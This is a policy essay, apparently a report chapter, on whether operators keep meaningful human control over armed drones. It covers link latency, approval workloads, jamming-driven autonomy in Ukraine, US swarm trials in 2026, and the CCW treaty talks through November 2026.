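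A better view could still help judgment indirectly, by saving time. Paterson's participants planned a path about a minute faster with the headset than with the tablet. An operator could use that minute to call troops near the vehicle and get evidence that no display of the UAV's own data could provide. But an armed force that bought the headset to save staff would probably expect the operator to use the minute to supervise another aircraft.

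## Lost links, short decision times and larger fleets since 2022

An operator who uses a spare minute to call troops on the ground may find that the aircraft can no longer receive the operator's answer. A good display helps the operator understand a request faster, but it can't get a refusal to an aircraft that has lost its data link or make a 45-second check fit into three seconds. In those cases the operator made the real decision earlier, if they made one at all, and what matters is how much they knew at that point.

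### Three seconds and a hundred metres

If a patrol aircraft flies at 50 metres a second and its video takes two seconds to reach the operator, the aircraft is already 100 metres past the place where the camera took each picture when it appears on the screen. With another second for the operator to react and two more for the command to travel back, the aircraft covers 250 metres between filming something and receiving an order about it. If the aircraft is flying straight at a vehicle, the operator cannot respond in time to anything that first comes into view in the last 250 metres.

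Software can correct part of this by using the aircraft's speed and course to draw it where it probably is now. It can't show anything that came into view after the camera took the picture, such as a child coming round a corner.

The number of approval requests sets a separate limit. Twenty requests in a minute leave three seconds for each, which is long enough to read a label and press a button. An operator who spends 45 seconds asking troops about each vehicle would need 15 minutes for all twenty. Keeping up with that rate would take 15 such operators, each with someone on the ground to ask. Fan-out doesn't capture this limit, because the aircraft may be flying well while requests pile up.

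Most operators would probably skip some requests. If examining a request properly takes 15 seconds, an operator can examine only four of the 20 that arrive each minute. The other 16 wait under management by consent, but under management by exception, with 30 seconds to veto each action, they go ahead unexamined.

Requiring the operator's consent is clearly safer here, but only as long as the operator is willing to leave alerts waiting. Adding an "approve all" button to clear the queue turns 20 decisions into one. Releasing no more than four requests a minute would preserve the operator's check on each request, but it would also slow the attacks, and speed is one of the main reasons for buying the software.

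### What jamming moved on board

Jamming overwhelms a radio signal with noise. It can cut the link between operator and aircraft and block the satellite signals the aircraft uses to find its position. Russia and Ukraine have both jammed heavily since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. According to War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, drone crews first responded with fibre-optic cables, which carry the control signal without radio, and both sides then turned to software that can identify and strike targets with little human help.

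The most common form of that software flies the drone only for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, after a person has selected the target, according to Kateryna Bondar, who studies Ukrainian military technology (Breaking Defense, 2025). Before this software, the pilot steered all the way to impact, and a jammed signal or a shaking hand could spoil the attack at the end.

At 50 metres a second, that last stretch takes between two and 20 seconds. The approval is at most 20 seconds old when the drone arrives, which isn't much worse than the five-second lag in the example with a working link. If the operator had a clear look at the target and a reason to believe it was hostile, handing over the final approach gives up little human control. The operator can call the drone off only if the link still works.

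Bondar's CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, helps explain the reluctance to return to manual flying. It reports that drones that steer themselves hit the target about 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 10% to 20% for those flown by hand. The exact figures deserve some caution because the report draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in the technology. But even if the figures are considerably exaggerated, self-steering drones would still hit more often.

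Such drones were still rare at the time. Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about one for every 200 drones the country built that year. In an operation near the village of Lyptsi that December, dozens of ground robots and drones were used without infantry, but people steered them remotely by hand. Stepanenko's 2025 review from the Institute for the Study of War has a similar conclusion in its title, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), a Norwegian article on jamming and AI drones, still described manual flight, with neural networks that recognise objects and steer the last part.

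#### When the software sees farther than the operator

The weak point in this arrangement is the claim that a person selects the target. According to CSIS, the range of target recognition in combat has increased from about 300 metres to an average of one kilometre, and up to two in good conditions. In *«Знайшов – уразив»*, a Radio Svoboda report on the Ukrainian army's use of AI, Martyshchenko quotes an enthusiast as saying that you may not even see the target yourself, while the AI detects it from a kilometre away and puts a square around it.

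An operator in that position is choosing a square, and by Taylor's test the approval is uncritical unless the operator has information the software lacks, such as where their own side's soldiers are.

Bondar described in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* how recognition software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody was killed, but the Ukrainians who saw the mistake concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine. She presents the rule that a person gives the final confirmation as more a safety measure than an ethical one. Units are probably more likely to keep the rule in wartime for that reason, since it protects their own soldiers. But it could weaken if the software became good at recognising friendly soldiers, even if it stayed bad at recognising civilians.

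CSIS also reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, which is an advantage for an army short of people. But that is only the time needed to learn the controls. Hawley complained that the Patriot crews knew their drills but had little practice at doubting the system.

The person giving the final confirmation may also be worn out. Olga Matveieva and Vasil Navumau interviewed twelve Ukrainian drone operators serving in active combat. According to the Swedish Defence University's *Open seminar* (2026), they found that the job is mostly maintenance, repair and coordination, using a mixture of state, commercial and volunteer-supplied equipment. They also found that the whole system gets worse when operators are exhausted and becomes reliable again after they rotate out and recover. None of the laboratory studies of supervision tested people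 who had spent the day repairing aircraft under fire, though twelve interviews can't give an error rate.

### One operator, several drones

Most Ukrainian drones still have one operator each. A guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence institute, describes the cheap, replaceable drones that dominate the war this way, and Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) contrasts Ukrainian units' use of one operator per drone with the swarms American commanders want.

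The best-documented exception is a system for cargo drones, described in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), published on 6 November. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans routes for the whole group so that the drones don't collide. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator sees them all in one interface, switches between them with a click, and takes manual control only in the final minutes.

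With this system, the person approves a destination and gets a second chance to look at the end. A recall seems possible while communications hold. The ministry reports that the battalion using the system doubled its deliveries within a month, but it doesn't publish the underlying numbers or say whether the battalion also got more drones.

Staggered take-offs suit operations in which one operator flies each drone by hand at the end of its flight. If each drone needs three minutes of hand flying and the drones arrive three minutes apart, the operator can handle a long line of them. If five arrive together, the last waits 12 minutes.

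Bombing raids with one pilot are a harder case. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, has assigned a single pilot to a raid of five bombers to save manpower. If the pilot examines each target before releasing a bomb, the arrangement resembles the cargo flights, but with higher stakes. If the pilot approves the whole raid at once, one decision covers five targets and becomes outdated at a different rate for each.

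#### What the makers claim

The boldest figures come from Swarmer, which makes software for coordinating drones. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, say its software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024. They describe an operator who assesses what the drones have found, confirms the target and decides whether to attack. They disclose that they develop such systems. The mission total alone doesn't show how many drones typically flew together or how often operators rejected a proposed target.

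A newsletter account of the same company's software, *Drone Swarms Go to War*, calls autonomous swarms a "battlefield staple" and says the drones decide among themselves which will attack first and when. This is compatible with Fink and Westlake's description if the person picks the target and the drones settle the order. But delegating the timing matters, because a drone that waits ten minutes for its turn attacks on an approval that is ten minutes old. "Staple" is also hard to reconcile with the one-to-one operation that RUSI and Defense One describe, and in 2025 CSIS found Ukrainian swarming still at the stage of small experiments.

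Having a person choose the target and software finish the approach is established practice, and at least one battalion flies cargo drones in groups. Groups of armed drones under one operator are also in use, but the evidence for their scale comes largely from people who sell them. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as next year, but this is a forecast.

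Fink and Westlake warn that once drones are in contested airspace and communications begin to fail, there may be little opportunity to correct weak intelligence. Autonomy can then speed up the consequences of a mistake that someone made before take-off. This warning goes somewhat against the makers' interest.

### The American trials of 2026

On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the US military's technology office in Silicon Valley, offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". According to *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the software should turn orders a commander gives by voice, typing or touch into instructions for a fleet of different vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose group is a partner in the project, said in the announcement that the human, "the ethical decision maker", must always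 understand what the system is doing and why. He also said he wanted to act faster to overwhelm adversaries. Both aims are reasonable, but he could not achieve both while handling 20 requests a minute.

The technical guidance for companies, quoted in Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026), requires a realistic picture of communications and of what the vehicles are doing by themselves, "preventing false assumptions of control". This would address the OFFSET commander's problem, in which the model town showed every vehicle where it had been half a minute earlier. A display that meets the requirement tells operators when they can't recall an aircraft, but it doesn't let them recall it.

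One of the guidance's sample orders tells vehicles to hold position and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A person would take this as an instruction to use judgment. For software that has lost its link, the order leaves a lot undefined, including what counts as a threat and how to respond to one. Unless people settle those points beforehand, they will be left to the software when something crosses the line.

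On 19 November the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, announced that it had advanced the programme. *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (Newsroom America, 2026) carries the announcement and describes software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of land, sea and air vehicles. A Navy SEAL on the project says it "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". The department expects the software to reduce operators' work and speed up responses. The announcement does not cover what the operator would have to approve, what they would see first, or whether they could call off an attack. The department will publish the results when the challenge is complete, so there is no evidence yet of how many vehicles one person managed or how many mistakes they caught.

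On 8 January, in the military's first "Swarm Forge" experiment, a leader drone and three expendable drones struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator of the official video said the leader drone would identify the targets. Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that one human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI.

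In Auterion's account the person approved three particular objects, while in the narrator's, taken literally, the person approved a search. Both could be true if the leader proposed targets and the person chose among them. It is unclear whether the operator could have cancelled the attack after approving it. Even with a cancel button, there would have been almost no time to use it, because the strikes came within seconds of each other. When attacks come one at a time, the first can reveal an error in time to stop the second. A simultaneous attack removes that chance, and a wrong designation leads to strikes on three targets instead of one.

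European companies are working on similar systems. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reports flight trials of SwarmMaster, which is also meant for a single operator.

### Deciding before launch

People who build and use these weapons argue, with good reason, that a drone can remain under human control even if its link is lost. A gunner can't call back a shell, but artillery is still considered under human control because the gunner decides before firing. A commander can likewise decide beforehand where a drone may attack, for how long, what kind of object it may attack, and what it must do if it loses contact. The Defense Post's *‘Voice-Controlled’ Drone Swarms?* reports that the Orchestrator's swarms will also have to stay within limits set by the operator.

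These limits can greatly reduce the number of wrong flags. The invented recogniser from the earlier example wrongly flags 10% of vehicles that aren't targets. If 50 such vehicles pass through its area in 20 minutes, it will flag about five, with nobody there to check. If the commander cuts both the area and the time to a quarter, and traffic falls in proportion, only about three will pass and the expected number of wrong flags will fall to about 0.3. The drone will also be less likely to find its target, so commanders will be tempted to set a larger area.

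The comparison with artillery is weaker than it looks, though, because a shell usually lands within a minute or so on a place that somebody chose, while a drone that searches for its own target later applies a stored description to whatever fits. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, a limit on target type that people had set in advance, also fit a descending Tornado aircraft.

Suppose a drone has permission to attack tanks in a valley for the next 20 minutes, and then the scene changes:

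| What changes after launch | Limit that prevents a wrong attack |
|---|---|
| The tank drives into a town outside the valley | Area |
| A ceasefire begins an hour later | Duration |
| A bus enters the valley | Target type, if the software recognises the bus |
| The crew climbs out to surrender | None |
| Allied troops capture the tank and drive it away | None |
| A family takes shelter behind the tank | None |

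In the last three rows, the object is still a tank in the right valley at the right time. A person watching could see the problem and recall the drone. If the link is down, the only protection left is an instruction for the drone to abandon the attack whenever it loses contact.

How much this matters depends mostly on how long the drone is on its own. If the chance of such a change is 1% each minute, it is about 0.3% over a 20-second final approach, 18% over 20 minutes and 45% over an hour. The true rate is unknown and will be far higher in a town than in an empty stretch of the front, but the risk grows with time at any rate. Limits set in advance can preserve a real human decision when the attack follows soon afterwards in a place with little besides the target, but they do so poorly when the drone spends an hour over a busy road.

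Instructing a drone to abandon its attack when it loses contact also has a military disadvantage. If an enemy learns that jamming sends drones home, a jammer becomes a cheap and complete defence. Armed forces moved these functions on board because of jamming, so they will be under heavy pressure to let the drone continue. A compromise is to let it continue against a particular object that a person has already chosen, but forbid it to look for another. The Ukrainians do something close to this in the last kilometre. Whether the law should require something similar is a question for the treaty talks.

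### Why civil fleets have it easier

Delivery and inspection drones also lose their links, but for them stopping is nearly always acceptable. A parcel drone that loses contact can hover, fly home or land at a prepared site, and the customer gets the parcel late. The drone needs no approval to do this, so an operator who is busy or asleep does no harm by not responding. People also usually have little to gain from jamming the drone, so the company can choose a cautious default.

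This is largely why aviation regulators can consider aircraft-to-pilot ratios that would be alarming for weapons. The basic American rules for small drones, in force since 2016, require the pilot to keep the aircraft in sight and fly only one at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants exceptions to companies that make a safety case, and by 2025 it had reportedly approved around 30 aircraft per pilot.

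In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, known as Part 108, for flights beyond the operator's sight at up to 400 feet. It would replace the individual exceptions with permits and certificates for companies. A "flight coordinator" would watch the flights and step in when necessary, and an operations supervisor would be responsible for the whole operation. A delivery company with a permit could have up to 100 active aircraft. This limit applies to the company's whole fleet and doesn't establish how many aircraft one person can follow.

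FleetScape's pilots had already lost track of much of what their drones were doing at ten aircraft, so a coordinator with 30 probably knows very little about most of them. That may be good enough for parcel delivery, because the coordinator doesn't need to understand every flight if each aircraft fails safely and reports the failure. An armed force can also assign 30 drones to one person, but it can't rely on them to fail safely if they have permission to continue an attack when the link fails.

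Even for parcels, the default takes planning. Hovering drains the battery, fixed-wing aircraft can't hover, and a road is a bad place to land. If a network failure sends 30 drones home at once with ten minutes of battery left, and the base can land one a minute, only ten will land in time. The company needs to have found landing sites for the other 20 before any drone takes off.

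## Meaningful human control in law and policy, 2012 to November 2026

The FAA can refuse a permit to a delivery company whose drones don't fail safely. No international body has similar power over armed drones, so each government decides how much a person must do before one of them attacks. Since 2014, governments have discussed in Geneva whether to agree on a common minimum. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers.

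### The American directive

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve every strike, though people often read it that way. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it sets out how the department may develop and field such weapons.

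A commander who decides where, when and against what to send a weapon has already made a judgment about the use of force, even if nobody approves the individual attack. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government explained that "appropriate" was a flexible term because no single level of human judgment suits every situation. For example, a rule that worked for a patrol over a town could be disastrous for a ship facing 20 missiles at once.

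The directive also requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them. Interfaces must be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and provide clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. Under the 2012 version, a UAV that normally relied on an operator to select its targets was not allowed to select new ones by itself when communications failed.

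The senior review doesn't apply to weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. The patrol aircraft in the running example wait for approval at level 5, so they would normally be exempt, even if the operator approved thirty labels without looking, because each approval formally selects a target. The department would still have to test the aircraft.

### How control became "meaningful"

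Article 36, a British organisation named after a treaty provision that requires governments to review new weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control, and Article 36 wanted it to explain what that control would involve in each attack.

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out the reasoning behind meaningful human control in 2016. They started from two claims that few people reject: a machine should not use force without any human control, and a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. If both are right, somebody has to work out how much more than a button control requires.

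### Two conditions, applied to one alert

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control. They apply both to a single system made up of the people, the machine and the organisation around them. The first condition, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

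Suppose aircraft 1 labels a lorry carrying pipes as a possible missile launcher. A check for tracking compares this alert with the same alert for a real launcher. If the two look alike from above and the operator approves both attacks, the most important fact, what the lorry is carrying, has no influence on the outcome, and the system fails. If the operator can send aircraft 4 for a side view and refuse the attack when the pipes become visible, the system responds to that fact. Patriot failed this test in 2003 because nothing connected what was known about Iraq's missiles to the criteria in the software.

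Tracing can fail even when everybody is competent. An engineer may know that the software confuses pipes with launchers. The commander may know that lorries carry pipes through the valley to a building site. The operator may know neither. Together, the engineer and the commander know enough to foresee the mistake, but no one person does. A briefing before the patrol on the software's common errors would do much to fix this.

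A system can also meet one condition and fail the other. Tracing is satisfied if a commander who thoroughly understands the software sends a drone to hunt tanks for 20 minutes. But if a tank's crew climbs out to surrender and the drone attacks anyway, the system has failed to track a reason not to attack that the commander would certainly have respected.

The two conditions are more useful for finding what a system lacks than for certifying that it is good enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set no threshold for how reliably a system must respond or how much somebody must understand. The people involved may also have conflicting reasons. For example, a commander may want to destroy a launcher before it fires, while the law requires precautions that take time. Anyone applying the tracking condition then has to decide which reason should prevail.

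### Control spread over an organisation

Most experiments on supervision study one person at one set of screens. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who studies military targeting, thinks the debate about autonomous weapons is similarly simplified. Her paper *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) describes a planned air strike. Before the aircraft take off, a commander sets the aims, analysts study the target, specialists choose a bomb and estimate the damage, and lawyers advise. The pilot may then release a satellite-guided bomb through cloud without seeing the target. Few people would call the strike uncontrolled, even though the pilot alone has little control over whether the target is right.

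On this view, a treaty focused on the last person to press a button would overlook most of the decisions that matter. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the Geneva talks raised the same issue in 2025 when he asked whether people could exercise control indirectly in some situations, for instance before a system selects its target.

Ekelhof's argument works best for fixed targets such as a bridge or a barracks, which will still be where the planners saw them. A patrol looks for vehicles that nobody knew about during planning. The planners can decide which kinds of vehicle are legitimate targets, but a person or software has to judge during the flight whether the lorry below aircraft 1 is one of them.

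People who share control must also share information. At Uruzgan, the analysts' warning had been weakened by the time it reached the troops on the ground, and at Kabul, everyone on the team made the same mistake. Many layers of review are evidence of control only if the people in them can get the information they need and can stop an attack.

### Blame without control

The operator may still take the blame when control fails elsewhere. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares operators of automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room suggested that a valve had closed, but it showed only that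 the system had sent the command to close it. The operators' mistakes still became a large part of the public explanation.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows why it can be hard to divide the blame fairly. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking at her phone. American accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent the complacency that such a job encourages. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, but the job required sustained watching, which people have done badly in studies since Mackworth's Clock Test.

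*Statement on Box V* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, connects the issue to the treaty talks, arguing that real accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Control has to come first because a government could easily adopt rules on individual accountability and neglect the ones on control. The operator who pressed "approve" would then be the obvious person to hold accountable, since the log would show that person's name and a time.

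### Is existing law enough?

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already prohibits attacks on civilians and requires attackers to take precautions. These duties apply to people whatever weapon they use. Russia therefore sees no convincing case for new restrictions. Its delegate told a meeting in September 2026 that human control is important but that each state should choose the form it takes, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He also said that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm from attacks.

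If self-steering drones in Ukraine hit the operator's chosen target several times as often as hand-flown ones, a rule requiring manual control until impact would cause more explosives to land off target. Türkiye made a narrower version of this argument. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that references to control and human judgment should not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

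The weakness of relying on existing law is that it has no rule on how much an operator must know before approving an attack or how long they should have to decide. A government that gave its operators three seconds per target could sincerely call this human control, and other governments would have little basis for disagreeing. Austria warned at the September meeting that having many national interpretations could undermine the law.

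The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop this law, wants a binding treaty that goes beyond it. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two main additions, one of which would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire these weapons.

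The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry troops, which may be a lawful target in the morning and a protected civilian object by the afternoon, after the army has returned it. A tank's legal status rarely changes in this way.

Together, these rules would keep the drone from making many of the decisions that depend most on context. But a tank that allied troops have just captured is still military by nature, so the drone would still need a person who can recall it. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because a software update could turn a drone that waits for approval into one that doesn't, and inspectors couldn't see the difference from outside. That is a reason not to expect too much from a treaty, but compliance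 with existing law is hard to verify too.

### What governments agreed in September

A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) spent 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 drafting "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. It adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026. The elements are not legally binding, but even governments that oppose a treaty accepted them.

The definition covers a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Legal scholar Aurel Sari points out in the blog post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the parts of this combination need only operate together. If one aircraft finds a vehicle and another attacks it, both could be part of one weapon. A distant computer that processes the images could also be part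 of it, and governments might then have to include that computer in their legal reviews of the weapon.

The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, stressed that the definition depends on what a system can do. A patrol aircraft that can attack without approval is therefore covered even when its operator approves every target. He also distinguished a particular formation identified by the people planning the attack from a category, such as "tanks", within which the machine picks its own targets. Letting the machine choose within a category does not exclude a weapon from the definition.

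An aircraft that physically can't attack until someone presses "approve" appears to fall outside the definition, even if that person approves without thinking. An earlier draft addressed this by extending the definition to weapons that need only "nominal human input" after activation, which Article 36 (2024) welcomed as a way to avoid loopholes. The December 2025 draft no longer included those words. The elements therefore do not address the situation that worried Taylor, in which a person is present and approves everything.

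Negotiators also weakened the draft rules on human control. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 draft included a ban on using autonomous weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". By January 2026 the draft required such control but no longer clearly banned weapons that lacked it. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) asked governments to add a clear ban on such weapons.

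In the final week, the order of the words became an issue. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" to apply to both judgment and control, according to its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Delegates ended up discussing "control and human judgment", which, read literally, could leave the control to a machine. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

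### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the elements. Counts of support for a treaty vary because they measure different things:

| Count | Number of countries |
|---|---|
| Have ever expressed general support for a binding instrument | 130 |
| Support negotiating on the basis of the experts' text | 76 |
| Voted on 29 October for a UN resolution urging negotiations on "an instrument" | 163 |
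| Supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument during the conference | 98 |

The first two figures come from *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026). The first must include countries outside the CCW, which has only 128 parties. The October resolution had wide support, but it left open whether the instrument would be binding. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it, and nine countries abstained, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

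Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. A protocol is an addition to the convention, binding on the countries that join it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft a year earlier.

The CCW decides by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. The United States favoured voluntary norms and opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Russia raised procedural objections and repeated that existing law was sufficient, according to Jurist. Early on 21 November, after late-night negotiations, the parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, but put off deciding whether it will be binding.

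The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, announced an agreement "to begin drafting an instrument" and called it a significant step forward. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces the announcement beside a press report in which campaigners call the outcome the lowest common denominator. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The praise and the criticism are both fair, because the experts' mandate has moved from formulating elements to drafting an instrument, but any government that blocked a binding treaty this year can do so again in 2028.

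### What an interface tester could measure

The experts will have two years to make the rules on control more precise. Many of those rules were already in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025. Later drafts changed some of them, and by July 2026 the text also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC. Much of the December draft is general, but a tester could turn several of its provisions into measurements:

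| Provision in the draft | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks | Whether the weapon stops at each limit |
| Deactivation "in a timely manner" | Seconds from the operator's command until the weapon stops |
| Understandable interfaces | Share of factual questions operators answer correctly when a simulation freezes |
| Measures against automation bias | Share of planted false labels that operators reject |

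The December draft sets no values for any of these. One drone might have permission to search two square kilometres for five minutes, while a second drone might have permission to search 200 square kilometres for ten hours. Both have limits on area and duration, but the second covers 100 times the area for 120 times as long. If traffic is equally dense, it has 12,000 times as much exposure to vehicles it might mistake for targets.

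The provision on deactivation has a larger gap. It recommends that weapons allow "timely" deactivation "and/or" destroy or disable themselves. A drone that blows itself up after 20 minutes would meet it even if no operator could stop it before then. "Timely" is also vague, since a command that takes two seconds to arrive would reach an aircraft circling at a distance in time, but not one a second from its target.

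In September, the chair revised the test of understanding to ensure that the weapon "can be understood", telling delegates that understanding itself is difficult to ensure (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, another automatic transcript). A manufacturer could meet the revised standard with a clear manual and a well-labelled screen. The earlier standard would have required an armed force to find out whether its operators actually understood the weapon, which SAGAT and similar methods can measure reasonably well.

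The December draft also does not specify how long an operator needs for a decision, how many aircraft one person may supervise, or what evidence the operator should have besides the machine's own label. Without a requirement for such evidence, an interface could pass every test in the table except the one with planted labels and still give its operator no way to discover that the "launcher" is a load of pipes.

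Negotiators have good reason not to write universal numbers into a treaty, because forty-five seconds per target would be reasonable for a patrol but far too long for missile defence. They could instead require each government, before fielding a weapon, to set its own figures for that weapon and show in realistic trials that its operators meet them. Other governments would then need to see the results. The December draft only encourages countries to share their legal review practices voluntarily, subject to security and commercial secrecy. A government could therefore find in its own trials that operators approved most of the false labels, and still field the weapon without telling anyone.
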